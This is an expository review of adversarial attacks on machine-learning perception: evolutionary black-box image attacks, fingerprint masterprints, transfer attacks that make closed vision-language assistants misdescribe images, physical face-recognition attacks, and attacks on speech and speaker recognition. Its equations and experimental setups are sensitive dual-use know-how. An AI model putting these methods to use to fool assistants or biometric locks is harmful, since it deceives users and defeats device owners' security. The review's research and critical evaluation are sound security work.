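Some attacks use no gradients, not even estimated ones, and instead evolve better perturbations from a pool of random ones. Tseng, Lai and colleagues (2025) proposed a black-box framework of this kind for attacking the models in consumer products in *AI Threats*, an article in IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine. The framework can use different search algorithms. They tried several classic metaheuristics, which are general search strategies that need only a way to rank candidate solutions, and added a quantum-inspired one that had an average success rate of 96.2%.

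In a simplified version of such a search, the program divides the image into blocks and represents each perturbation as a string of bits, where a 1 brightens a block by ε and a 0 darkens it by ε. It starts with ten random strings. It applies each one to the image, queries the model and uses the score for the target label as the string's fitness. It then keeps the fitter strings (selection) and makes new ones from them (variation), for example by joining half of one string to half of another and flipping a few bits at random. The program scores the new strings and repeats the cycle until one of them fools the model or the queries run out.

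Quantum-inspired methods mainly change the variation step. The same group had described one such method two years earlier, and *Amplitude-Ensemble Quantum-Inspired Tabu Search Algorithm for Solving 0/1 Knapsack Problems* (Tseng, Lai and colleagues, 2023) gives the full procedure. Instead of a pool of parents, the program stores two numbers for each bit, α and β, with α² + β² = 1. Each new candidate gets a 1 at that position with probability β², which starts at 50%.

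After scoring ten candidates, the program pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Where the better candidate in a pair has a 1 and the worse has a 0, the program rotates (α, β) slightly to make a 1 more likely. In the opposite case it rotates (α, β) the other way, and where the two candidates agree it does nothing. The rotation is 1.8 degrees for the first pair, half that for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A rotation of 1.8 degrees raises a probability of 50% to 53.1%. If the better candidate has a 1 and the worse a 0 in all five pairs, the probability rises from 50% to 57.1% in one round, and after about eleven such rounds the bit is practically certain to be 1.

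The program is ordinary Python that borrows its terms from quantum physics, and each "qubit" is a pair of stored numbers. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that quantum-inspired metaheuristics in general run on classical computers. An attacker therefore needs no quantum hardware, but also gets no quantum speed-up.

The 2023 experiments were on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most profitable set of items under a weight limit. With ten candidates and 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 evaluations, the new algorithm reached its best solution about 29% sooner on average than the version it replaced. The advantage shrank from 35% with 100 items to 21% with 500, although at 2,000 items the new algorithm still found better solutions than the others it was compared with. An image can have tens of thousands of values, so these results don't show how well the search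 works on images.

The 2025 article reports that its quantum-inspired attack does nearly as well as white-box attacks. This is plausible, since *GreedyPixel* (2025), which alters an image pixel by pixel, also reports nearly closing the gap in precision between black-box and white-box attacks, on ImageNet and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The quantum-inspired attack's average success rate of 96.2% is harder to interpret, because the article's abstract doesn't give the models, image sets, perturbation sizes or query budgets behind it, and success rates depend heavily on all four. For example, population-based attacks tend to do better on tiny images of handwritten digits than on large photographs, and an average over both would hide the difference.

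This kind of search would fail on a locked phone even without the limit on attempts, because the phone responds to every failed candidate in the same way, so the algorithm cannot rank them. The 96.2% figure is more relevant to an online service that returns scores and allows heavy use.

### Fingerprints that match many people

One older experiment avoided the limit on attempts by completing its search before any attempt on a device. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for artificial fingerprints that would each match many different people. They first trained a generative network on real fingerprint images so that it could turn a list of numbers into a realistic print. An evolution strategy then searched for lists that produced such widely matching prints. It drew a batch of lists around a current centre, generated the prints, and counted how many people a fingerprint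 recogniser wrongly matched to each. It then shifted the centre and spread of the next batch towards the lists with the most false matches. The search counted false matches across a whole database, so the attacker needed nothing from any particular victim.

Phones looked like a natural target because their small sensors capture only part of a fingertip, so a phone stores several partial prints for each finger and an impostor has to match only one. If an impostor's print has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given partial print (an invented figure), storing twelve raises the chance of a match to about 1 in 830. A print designed to match many people has an even higher chance, so Apple's odds for a random person's finger don't apply to it.

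A single print can't match everyone, and a second one adds nothing if it matches the same people as the first. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) therefore bred sets of prints to cover as many users as possible within a given number of attempts, and these sets did significantly better than prints bred one at a time. The prints in both papers were images for a recogniser to compare. To use one on a phone, somebody would have to turn it into a fake finger that the sensor accepts.

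### Transfer to current vision-language models

An attacker who uses transfer doesn't need to query the target model while preparing the image. The most recent measurements are of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Phone assistants and smart glasses use these models to answer questions about what the camera captures. The best-known commercial models are closed, so outsiders can attack them only as black boxes.

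In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make closed-source multimodal models interpret one picture as another. They took 1,000 photographs, assigned each an unrelated target photograph, and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 16/255. Their surrogates were five freely available image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into embeddings, including three versions of CLIP. Over 300 steps, the attack pulled the altered image's embeddings towards those of the target. It compared the pictures both whole and in parts, sorting small patches into ten groups and pairing each group with similar ones in the target. At every step it averaged the gradient over five copies of the image, ranging from a quarter to four times the normal brightness, each with a random colour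 cast. Without these copies, the success rate in a smaller trial fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

A rival attack, M-Attack-V2, addresses how much the surrogate models' gradients vary between crops of the same image. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that even when two crops shared 60% of their area, the cosine similarity between their gradients was below 0.1. An attack that uses one crop at a time therefore keeps changing direction. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients over many crops, which cancels much of what is specific to each crop and keeps what they have in common.

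Jia and colleagues ran both attacks on eleven commercial models:

| Model | Their own attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 50.6% |
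| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 55.3% |

The stronger attack succeeded more than half the time on every model. It averaged 86.3% against six open models, so keeping a model closed provides only modest protection. The attack succeeded less often on the newer OpenAI models than on the older ones, but slightly more often on the newest Gemini than on its predecessors. Jia and colleagues also repeated two older attacks on the first six commercial models they tested, and these succeeded less than 1% of the time. A low success rate in an old paper may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a robust model.

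Zhao and colleagues report higher figures for M-Attack-V2 on later models: 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They chose surrogates to suit the attack, while Jia and colleagues ran it with their own, so the higher figures do not show that models are getting weaker. Scores also depend on the choice of images. Three attacks each scored about ten percentage points higher on a sample of 100 image pairs than on the full 1,000.

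"Success" is also defined fairly loosely here. In the test by Jia and colleagues, the model under attack described the altered picture and the target picture in up to 25 words each. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the descriptions were, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. A photograph of a dog that the model describes as a bowl of fruit would count if the target showed fruit. This error is serious for someone who relies on an assistant to tell them what is in front of them, but it is a much weaker result than making the assistant obey a command or open a lock, which these experiments did not attempt. The success rates also do not apply to face matchers, which have different training data and sometimes different sensors.

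The experiment used no camera, and how much that matters depends on how the picture reaches the assistant. If someone sends an altered image in a message or puts it on a web page, the assistant receives a file, much as in the experiment. Compression along the way would give little protection. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the attack's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3% in the 100-pair sample. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. Smart glasses photograph the scene themselves, so an attack through their camera would have to be physical.

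## Laboratory trials in front of a camera

A pattern worn on the face changes at several stages before it reaches the face matcher. A printer cannot make every colour and gets many of the others slightly wrong. Distance determines how many pixels the pattern covers, the angle of the head distorts its shape, and the light in the room shifts its colours. The lens blurs it and the sensor adds noise. The camera's software then fills in missing colour values, corrects the white balance and compresses the image. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, notes that early patches designed without regard to this processing lost much of their effect once a real camera captured them. Denoising software may also remove a patch as if it were noise.

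In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues misled a face recognition network every time by changing the pixels of the face in image files by an average of 1.7. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the perturbation. A physical attack therefore needs much larger changes, and they have to fit on something a person can wear or hold.

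### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way to prepare for conditions the attacker can't control. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works well on average across many simulated views:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))], averaged over t drawn from T

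x is the original image or surface, x′ the altered one, and y the label the attacker wants. T is a range of conditions, and each t is one combination of them, such as a certain angle, brightness and noise level. The second term keeps the change small in the image the camera would capture, and λ sets the weight of that term.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program draws a random sample of conditions at every step, computes the gradient under each and follows the mean gradient. For a solid object, the program renders it from each sampled viewpoint. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of colours at points on the object's surface, so the program can trace the gradient back to the colours to be printed.

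Against a face matcher, the attacker would maximise the average of s(f(t(x + δ)), e), the similarity to the victim's embedding. Suppose pattern A scores 0.95 from the front and 0.40 when the wearer turns slightly, while pattern B scores 0.74 and 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, only B works in both positions. An attacker using only one frontal photograph would choose A, but B has the higher average. A pattern with a high average can still fail in a few views if it scores well enough in the others.

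Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, with full access to an image classifier. They allowed for any rotation, light from half to twice the normal level, and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of them and the baseball an espresso in 59. It identified the turtle correctly in only 2 photographs and the baseball in 10.

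Preparing for more varied conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. The method also isn't guaranteed to work outside the simulated range, so an attacker who prepares for indoor light may fail in sunlight.

### Smooth patterns in printable colours

Cameras capture abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels poorly. Sharif and colleagues therefore added a penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between each pixel of the perturbation and its neighbours:

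TV(δ) = Σ √[(δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

A square of 10 by 10 pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 like a chessboard has a total variation of about 133, while a square of the same size that is black on one side and white on the other has a total variation of 10. The penalty on total variation therefore pushes the attack towards broad patches of colour, which also look more like ordinary decoration.

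A second penalty deals with the printer. If P is the set of colours it can produce, the non-printability score of a pixel with colour c is

NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, multiplied over all p in P

The score is zero if c is in the set, and it is large if c is far from every printable colour. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 representative colours. The full problem for impersonation was then

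minimise Σ L(x + δ, target) + κ₁ TV(δ) + κ₂ NPS(δ), with the first sum over a set of photographs x of the attacker

Using several photographs and slightly shifting and tilting the pattern at every step served a similar purpose to expectation over transformation, which came a year later. This earlier method covered a much narrower range of conditions, since all the photographs showed the attacker from the front.

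### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed their patterns on glossy photo paper with an inkjet printer, for about 22 cents, and stuck them to real spectacle frames. Three of the researchers wore the frames and stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the team took 30 to 50 photographs in each session. The team attacked two networks that it had trained and had full access to, one that could recognize 10 people and one that could recognize 143.

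Dodging worked in at least 97% of photographs in five of six cases. The exception was a man who had worn glasses in the network's training photographs. Normal frames failed on him completely, and larger ones, covering 10% of the image, worked 80% of the time. Impersonation was less even:

| Wearer | People the network knew | Target | Photographs classified as the target | Classified as the target and above the threshold |
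|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 10 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Second researcher | 10 | Third researcher | 88% | 75% |
| Third researcher | 10 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| First researcher | 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Second researcher | 143 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| Third researcher | 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closer to the situation on a phone. Without a threshold, the network has to name one of ten people, so an impersonation succeeds whenever the target scores higher than the other nine. The threshold in this experiment applied to the network's confidence in its choice, and it eliminated both of the weaker impersonations.

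These results are now ten years old, and the trial included no liveness detection. It showed that an attacker with full knowledge of the network could use a cheap printed object to make a live wearer pass for a chosen person in front of a camera. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

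### Patches

The frames were made for one wearer and one target. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead made a sticker that would work in any scene. They applied expectation over transformation to the background as well as the viewing conditions:

maximise E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))], averaged over images x, locations l and transformations t

Brown and colleagues designed a patch with no limit on how much it could differ from an ordinary object. When they put a printed copy on a table with a banana, the output of the image classifier they had used to design it changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that they had not used in the design, but only when it filled much of the picture. They suggested that the effect was limited partly because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

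*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch designed for dodging, which means preventing a system from recognising the wearer. The search for a pattern added blurred blobs one at a time and kept those that most reduced the wearer's similarity to their own photographs. It needed only the scores of ArcFace, a widely used open-source face matcher, and about 10,000 queries.

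Ten people wore the printed paper patch and walked towards a camera for a minute indoors and a minute outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. In 63% to 72% of video frames, ArcFace rated a stranger's photo in a database as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own reference photos. FaceNet, an older matcher that was not used to design the patch, made this mistake in 92% to 99% of frames. The wearers needed nothing other than the patch, and the trial did not include liveness detection.

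The higher figure for FaceNet may come mostly from hiding the forehead behind someone else's skin, while the effect on ArcFace depends on the computed pattern. In tests on image files, Kaznacheev and colleagues also pasted a piece of another person's forehead over the same area, without optimising it. On one set of photographs, this defeated FaceNet in 68% of cases and ArcFace in 6%, compared with 86% and 81% for the optimised patch. The video trial did not include this comparison.

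*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tests such a patch, displayed on a phone screen, against a commercial camera. That makes it a product test. Trials of textured 3D masks and patterned clothing on commercial devices are also product tests.

### Painted faces

Paper patches fit a moving face badly. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that people could paint on their skin. They restricted the search to stripes and chevrons described by a few numbers for width, angle and colours. A program laid each pattern over photographs of faces, measured how similar the painted faces were to other photographs of the same people, and adjusted the numbers to reduce that similarity. The aim was again dodging, and one pattern was meant to work for everyone.

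Twenty people then took part in a trial with water-based face paint, which took 5 to 10 minutes to apply. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, with no paint, with a random pattern and with each of two optimised patterns. They tested whether ten open-source matchers, without liveness detection, could match photographs of the same person. The table gives recognition accuracy for four of the matchers and the mean for all ten. The last column comes from an earlier simulation, in which an image generator drew the same optimised pattern on photographs of other people.

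| Matcher | No paint | Random pattern, painted | Best pattern, painted | Best pattern, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (version 1) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| FaceNet (version 2) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| Mean of ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

Painting a random pattern on the face lowered the matchers' recognition rate by about 5 percentage points, and optimising the pattern lowered it by another 15. Without the random pattern as a control, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the optimisation. FaceNet was again unusually easy to fool, but several of the stronger matchers still recognised more than 90% of the painted faces.

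The simulation identified the most effective pattern but was badly wrong about the size of the effect. Some of the gap may come from the photographs, because the simulation used celebrity pictures from the web, while the trial used sharp, evenly lit pictures taken within a day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint moved similarity scores towards the threshold, but that the recognition task was so easy that many scores stayed above it. The same paint might work better in a dim street, with an old reference photograph.

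Several participants also said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. This is anecdotal, since the paper doesn't report how many participants said so or whether the random pattern had the same effect. Even if the effect is real, it is only a false reject.

### A reflected face

Impersonation was the aim of Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, who adapted Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion of the nineteenth century. A sheet of glass stands at 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker. A tablet lying flat below it displays the victim's face, and the glass reflects this image into the camera, where it mixes with the attacker's own:

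captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% here. For the two faces to contribute equally, the tablet's image must therefore be about ten times as bright as the attacker's face, the highest ratio tested. The attack uses a tablet and the glass from a picture frame, and it requires no computation against a model.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop and filmed them through the glass with an iPhone. They varied the strength of the attack by changing the laptop's brightness, but a real attacker would have to darken the room or find a brighter display. They argue that using live subjects instead of photographs would not have changed their conclusions.

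They extracted 8,482 frames from the videos and tried them on five open-source matchers. The next table uses a threshold meant to accept 1% of strangers:

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the reflected person | Frames accepted as an uninvolved third person |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% |

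The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l provide some evidence of impersonation, because their only wrong matches were to the reflected person. At least one frame succeeded in 22 of the 100 videos with AdaFace and in 27 with buffalo_l. These rates include frames with a weak reflection or none, so the attack at full strength probably does better. The paper's more striking result, that ArcFace accepted 33% of attack frames, comes from a threshold meant to accept 5% of strangers. About three quarters of those accepted frames matched somebody who was neither the attacker nor the victim. Such a match would not unlock a phone with one enrolled owner. Both thresholds are also much more lenient than Face ID's, for which Apple gives odds of one in a million that a random person could unlock the phone.

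*Ghost Attack* is the only one of these trials that included liveness detection. Three detectors accepted 80% to 95% of frames with the reflection at full strength, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack evades them. But the same detectors accepted 90% to 95% of frames with no reflection, and those frames showed a photograph on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject. Adding the reflection made two of the three less likely to accept a frame. The detectors were poor at spotting this laptop screen, so the results don't show whether the attack would evade a good detector. None of the detectors used a depth sensor, which would presumably still measure the attacker's own face through the glass.

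### Interference with the camera

In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), the same two researchers also tried to disturb the camera itself. They placed a loop of copper wire around an unmodified Samsung phone, at most 3 cm away, and fed it a radio-frequency signal. The signal disrupted the timing of the front camera's sensor readout and produced faint coloured bars across the picture. They chose the signal by its visible effect and did not optimise it against any face matcher. Their equipment cost about $3,400, mostly for a signal generator, and they estimate that cheaper parts would reduce this to about $400.

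The phone again filmed photographs on a laptop, this time of 50 people, and nobody took part in person. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test liveness detection. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000, the interference raised the share of failed matches from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial matcher, and from under 1% to 100% for DINOv3. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image model with no special training on faces, so its result is weak evidence about phones. Three other open-source matchers went from 5% or 6% to about 8%, and the remaining two made no errors.

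This is dodging, and a failed match leaves a phone locked, although the researchers describe a thief with a stolen phone as a close parallel to their experiment. They also report that up to 96% of the people in the videos were accepted as somebody else, but at a threshold set so that 5% of pairs of different people in the same set would match without any interference. At that setting, each person already matches two or three of the other 49 on average. At the strictest threshold, the figure was 14% for one matcher, 2% for VeriLook and zero for the other five. The attacker also cannot choose whom the disturbed image will resemble.

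The attack might still stop a home camera from recognising familiar faces. Someone who can hold a coil within 3 cm of the lens could also tape over it, but a camera that keeps recording normal-looking video is less likely to raise an alarm than one that goes dark.

### How much a physical trial can show

Physical trials can overturn a conclusion drawn from tests on image files, as those with painted faces did, but they don't always produce lower success rates. The forehead patch misled FaceNet in 86% or 87% of file tests and in more than 90% of video frames, although the two tests defined success differently. On files, the score had to fall below a threshold, while on video a stranger had to score higher than the wearer. Trials also reveal practical requirements that a calculation leaves out, such as larger eyeglass frames for a man who usually wears glasses.

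The samples are small, and counting photographs makes them look larger. Thirty photographs of one person in the same frames are close to a single trial repeated, because whatever makes the frames work or fail is nearly the same in each. In the eyeglass study, it is better to count pairs of wearer and target. Four of the six pairs passed the threshold at least some of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the share of all such pairs that would do so runs from about 22% to 96%, but this assumes the pairs were independent, which they were not, because three people supplied all six.

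The participants all stood where they were told, faced the camera and wore the pattern correctly. A thief attacking a phone would also hold still and try to get the angle right, so this cooperation matters little for that kind of attack. But it matters a great deal for dodging a doorbell camera, which sees people at distances and in light they haven't chosen, and may get many frames to work with.

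Most of the targets were open-source matchers or networks the researchers had trained themselves. VeriLook was the only commercial matcher these studies tested through a camera. When the interference defeated it for a given person, it failed on every frame, unlike any of the open matchers. Results from open models may therefore not reliably predict how the proprietary matchers in phones behave. The targets also lacked a phone's other protections, including the limit of a few failed attempts.

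The evidence is much stronger for dodging than for impersonation. Dozens of people have evaded recognition with paper or paint, sometimes against matchers that the attackers had not used to design the attack. In these trials, only the three researchers in 2016 impersonated a chosen person live, and they knew every parameter of the network they were fooling.

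## Laboratory trials with altered sound

A sound file is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech, and an attacker can change each one slightly, as with the pixels of a photograph. The output is more complicated than an image classifier's, because a speech recogniser returns a whole sentence instead of a single label. A sound played in a room also reaches the microphone together with its echoes, which can weaken or distort the computed perturbation.

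### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on speech systems, describes how a typical recogniser of that time worked. It cut the recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and measured how much energy each frame had at different frequencies. A neural network used these measurements to give every frame a probability for each letter and for a blank. A decoder then merged repeated letters and removed the blanks, so that "ll-oo-ckk" became "lock".

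Many sequences can produce the same word. Over three frames, five sequences give "no": nno, noo, n-o, -no and no-. The probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all five. If every frame gives "n" and "o" a probability of 0.4 each and the blank 0.2, that sum is 0.224.

Carlini and Wagner used this sum when they adapted their image attack to speech in 2018. In outline, the attacker solves

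minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), where L = −log p(t | x + δ)

Here x is the recording, t is the sentence the attacker wants, and p(t | x + δ) is its total probability. Because the loss counts every sequence that yields the sentence, the attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur. The attacker computes the gradient back through the network and the frequency measurements to the 16,000 numbers that represent each second of the recording. The white-box attack targeted DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that is now well out of date. Abdullah and colleagues list the attack as working only on audio files.

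### Hiding the change from listeners

People often cannot hear a quiet sound that is close in time and pitch to a louder one, an effect called masking. Audio compression has long relied on it, and attackers can use the same calculations. For each short stretch of time i and each band of frequencies j, a model of human hearing gives a threshold M(i, j) below which the original recording would hide an added sound. The attacker then requires

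P(i, j) ≤ M(i, j) for every i and j

where P is the power of the perturbation. Such a perturbation can be strong where the recording is loud, while a uniform limit would have to suit the quietest moments as well. The method is still in use. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), which tests a defence for models that hold spoken conversations, takes its thresholds from the MPEG-1 standard, the origin of MP3.

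Software can weaken attacks hidden in sound that people don't hear by removing that sound. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, reproduced an attack that puts its noise between 7 and 8 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive. It reduced a speaker recogniser's accuracy to 31.3%. Filtering out everything above 7 kHz beforehand raised accuracy to 79.3%, and a 6.5 kHz cut-off raised it to 92%.

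### Room echo and geometry

If a loudspeaker played a single click, the microphone would record the click followed by a series of fainter copies from the walls, floor and furniture. This recording is the room impulse response, r. Any other sound played from the same spot arrives as its convolution with r:

y[n] = Σₖ r[k] · (x + δ)[n − k]

The microphone receives the sound plus delayed and weakened copies of it. For example, an echo with half the amplitude of the direct sound might travel 3.4 metres further and arrive 10 milliseconds later. A 500 Hz tone completes exactly five cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it and raises its amplitude by half. A 550 Hz tone completes five and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and halves its amplitude. If the two tones have equal amplitude in the audio file, the 500 Hz tone is therefore three times as strong as the other at the microphone.

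Attackers deal with this by expectation over transformation, the method used for printed patterns, with rooms in place of viewing angles:

minimise the average of L((x + δ) * r, t) over many impulse responses r

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) simulated more than 700 rooms and used all of them at every step. It also applied a filter twice, once to imitate the loudspeaker and once to imitate the microphone.

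*Imperio* (2019) tested attacks prepared without any knowledge of the room in an office of 31 square metres, a meeting room of 38 and a lecture room of 77. The attacks worked best in the lecture room, even though it had the most echo. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) found almost no difference between preparing for positions in a single simulated room and preparing for 32 or 128 rooms, so the relative position of loudspeaker and listener may matter more than the room itself. Raising the volume doesn't always help. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), a loud perturbation exceeded what the microphone could record, and the resulting distortion spoiled the attack.

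Making a recogniser fail is much easier than making it output a chosen sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) altered 100 recordings of three speakers, played them through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) was 78.23% for the altered recordings and 7.45% for unaltered ones played in the same way, so the playback itself caused few of the errors. A user would notice an assistant misunderstanding most of what they said, but these errors give an attacker no control over the assistant.

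Few physical trials vary the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone much, because each position needs a new recording. Tests for *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) took place in difficult conditions, beside a busy street and in a parked car, but the microphone was always 18 inches from the loudspeaker and directly in front of it. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, therefore built a fast simulator and used it for more than 8 million evaluations, alongside some real-world tests. Taking account of the acoustics increased the word error rate of two widely used recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec, by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 20%, for example, to 38.9%. Word error rate measures failed recognition, not whether the recogniser heard a command the attacker chose.

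Cullen and colleagues also propose two signal-to-noise ratios, one for how noticeable the attack is at its source and one for its effect on the victim's system. Most papers give a single ratio, which can't describe both. In open space, sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles. If the attacker's loudspeaker is one metre from the microphone and four metres from the user, the perturbation reaches the user 12 decibels weaker than it reaches the device. If the distances are swapped, it reaches the user 12 decibels stronger. Published figures for how quiet a perturbation is in an audio file are therefore a poor guide to who would notice it in a room.

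### Speaker recognition and FakeBob

Speaker recognition, much like face matching, compares a similarity score S with a threshold θ. The attacker needs to raise S but does not have to change the words.

The best-known attack of this kind is FakeBob, which Guangke Chen, Sen Chen and colleagues presented in 2021 in *Who is Real Bob?*. It is a score-based black-box attack that estimates the gradient in much the same way as those on images and uses it to minimise

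max(θ − S(x + δ), −κ)

where κ is a safety margin. The attacker usually doesn't know θ, so FakeBob estimates it first. It guesses a value slightly above the current score, alters the recording until the score reaches the guess, and checks whether the system accepts the speaker. If not, it raises the guess and tries again. A home assistant that either responds or stays silent gives the attacker no score to work with.

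Some perturbations are universal, meaning that they work on recordings they were not computed for. In *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), a universal perturbation at about −19 decibels made the system recognise a chosen speaker in 99.95% of attempts on average. A quieter one, at −34 decibels, was less reliable, with an average of 84% and a minimum of 53%. Large-scale tests of speaker recognition often simulate the room. *AS2T* (2022) did so because thorough physical trials are difficult, and its simulation included recorded background noise such as music and chatter.

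Travers and colleagues doubted that such attacks would work against an institution that is looking for them. They studied the kind of voice biometrics banks use, where staff may listen to a suspicious login and software can inspect the recording at several stages. In this setting, an attack has to convince a trained listener that it could be an ordinary call. The alterations can be audible, since nobody has the original recording for comparison.

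Researchers briefly trained 119 people and asked them to rate recordings as normal or abnormal. The listeners rated songs with hidden commands, from the Devil's Whisper attack, abnormal 93.7% of the time, compared with 46% for genuine but noisy recordings. They rated recordings with a small computed perturbation normal almost as often as clean, genuine speech. A song can hide a command from someone who is half listening, but it would seem out of place in a phone call to a bank.

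To get past the software as well, Travers and colleagues added a second goal to the optimisation:

maximise λ · (model's error) − (1 − λ) · (change in the spectrogram)

A spectrogram shows the energy at each frequency over time. With full access to the system, the method halved the change in the spectrogram for the same loss of accuracy, while the change in the sound itself grew by only a quarter. The black-box version was less effective because the attacker cannot see the intermediate stages and queries return only the final answer. A surrogate has to resemble the target's internal workings as well as its outputs, which is much harder to achieve.

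### Why chosen sentences rarely transferred

Makers of voice assistants don't publish their speech recognisers, so an attacker without query access depends on transfer, meaning that audio computed to fool one model also fools another. Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under nearly ideal conditions. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, some differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter 98 recordings that all the copies had transcribed correctly, so that they would be transcribed as sentences such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial files that worked on the copy they were computed for. None worked on another copy, even one trained with the same seed, and the target sentence never appeared among another copy's ten most likely transcriptions.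 Projected gradient descent produced another 239,968 files, none of which transferred.

The roughly 257,000 files all came from 98 recordings, and many were snapshots from different steps of the same optimisation, so the test was smaller than the total suggests. Still, the low transfer rate is striking, given how well attacks on image models transfer. One likely reason is that the whole sentence has to transfer. If each of 20 letters had a 90% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all 20 would do so only 12% of the time. Easier targets transferred more often, which fits this explanation. When the target was the copy's second-ranked transcription, usually a slight mishearing of the original, 40% of the stronger perturbations transferred.

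Abdullah and colleagues attributed the attacks' failure to transfer between copies with the same seed to tiny random differences in how graphics processors calculate, which add up during training. They concluded that attacks of this kind posed little threat to assistants such as Alexa. They were more concerned about sounds that exploit the fixed processing before the neural network. These sounds depend less on the model and had already worked on many systems. However, the versions that leave speech sounding clean could only cause errors, not produce a chosen sentence.

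One of the 2020 review's assumptions has since become weaker, because developers now often reuse a published audio encoder, the part of a model that turns sound into embeddings, instead of training their own. For example, the open audio-language model Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder. An attacker who downloads the same encoder has an exact copy of part of the target.

### When the model can act

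A transcriber only outputs words, and the software that receives them accepts only certain requests. An audio-language model with tools can also instruct other programs, for example to search the web or send email, and several different answers can lead to the same action.

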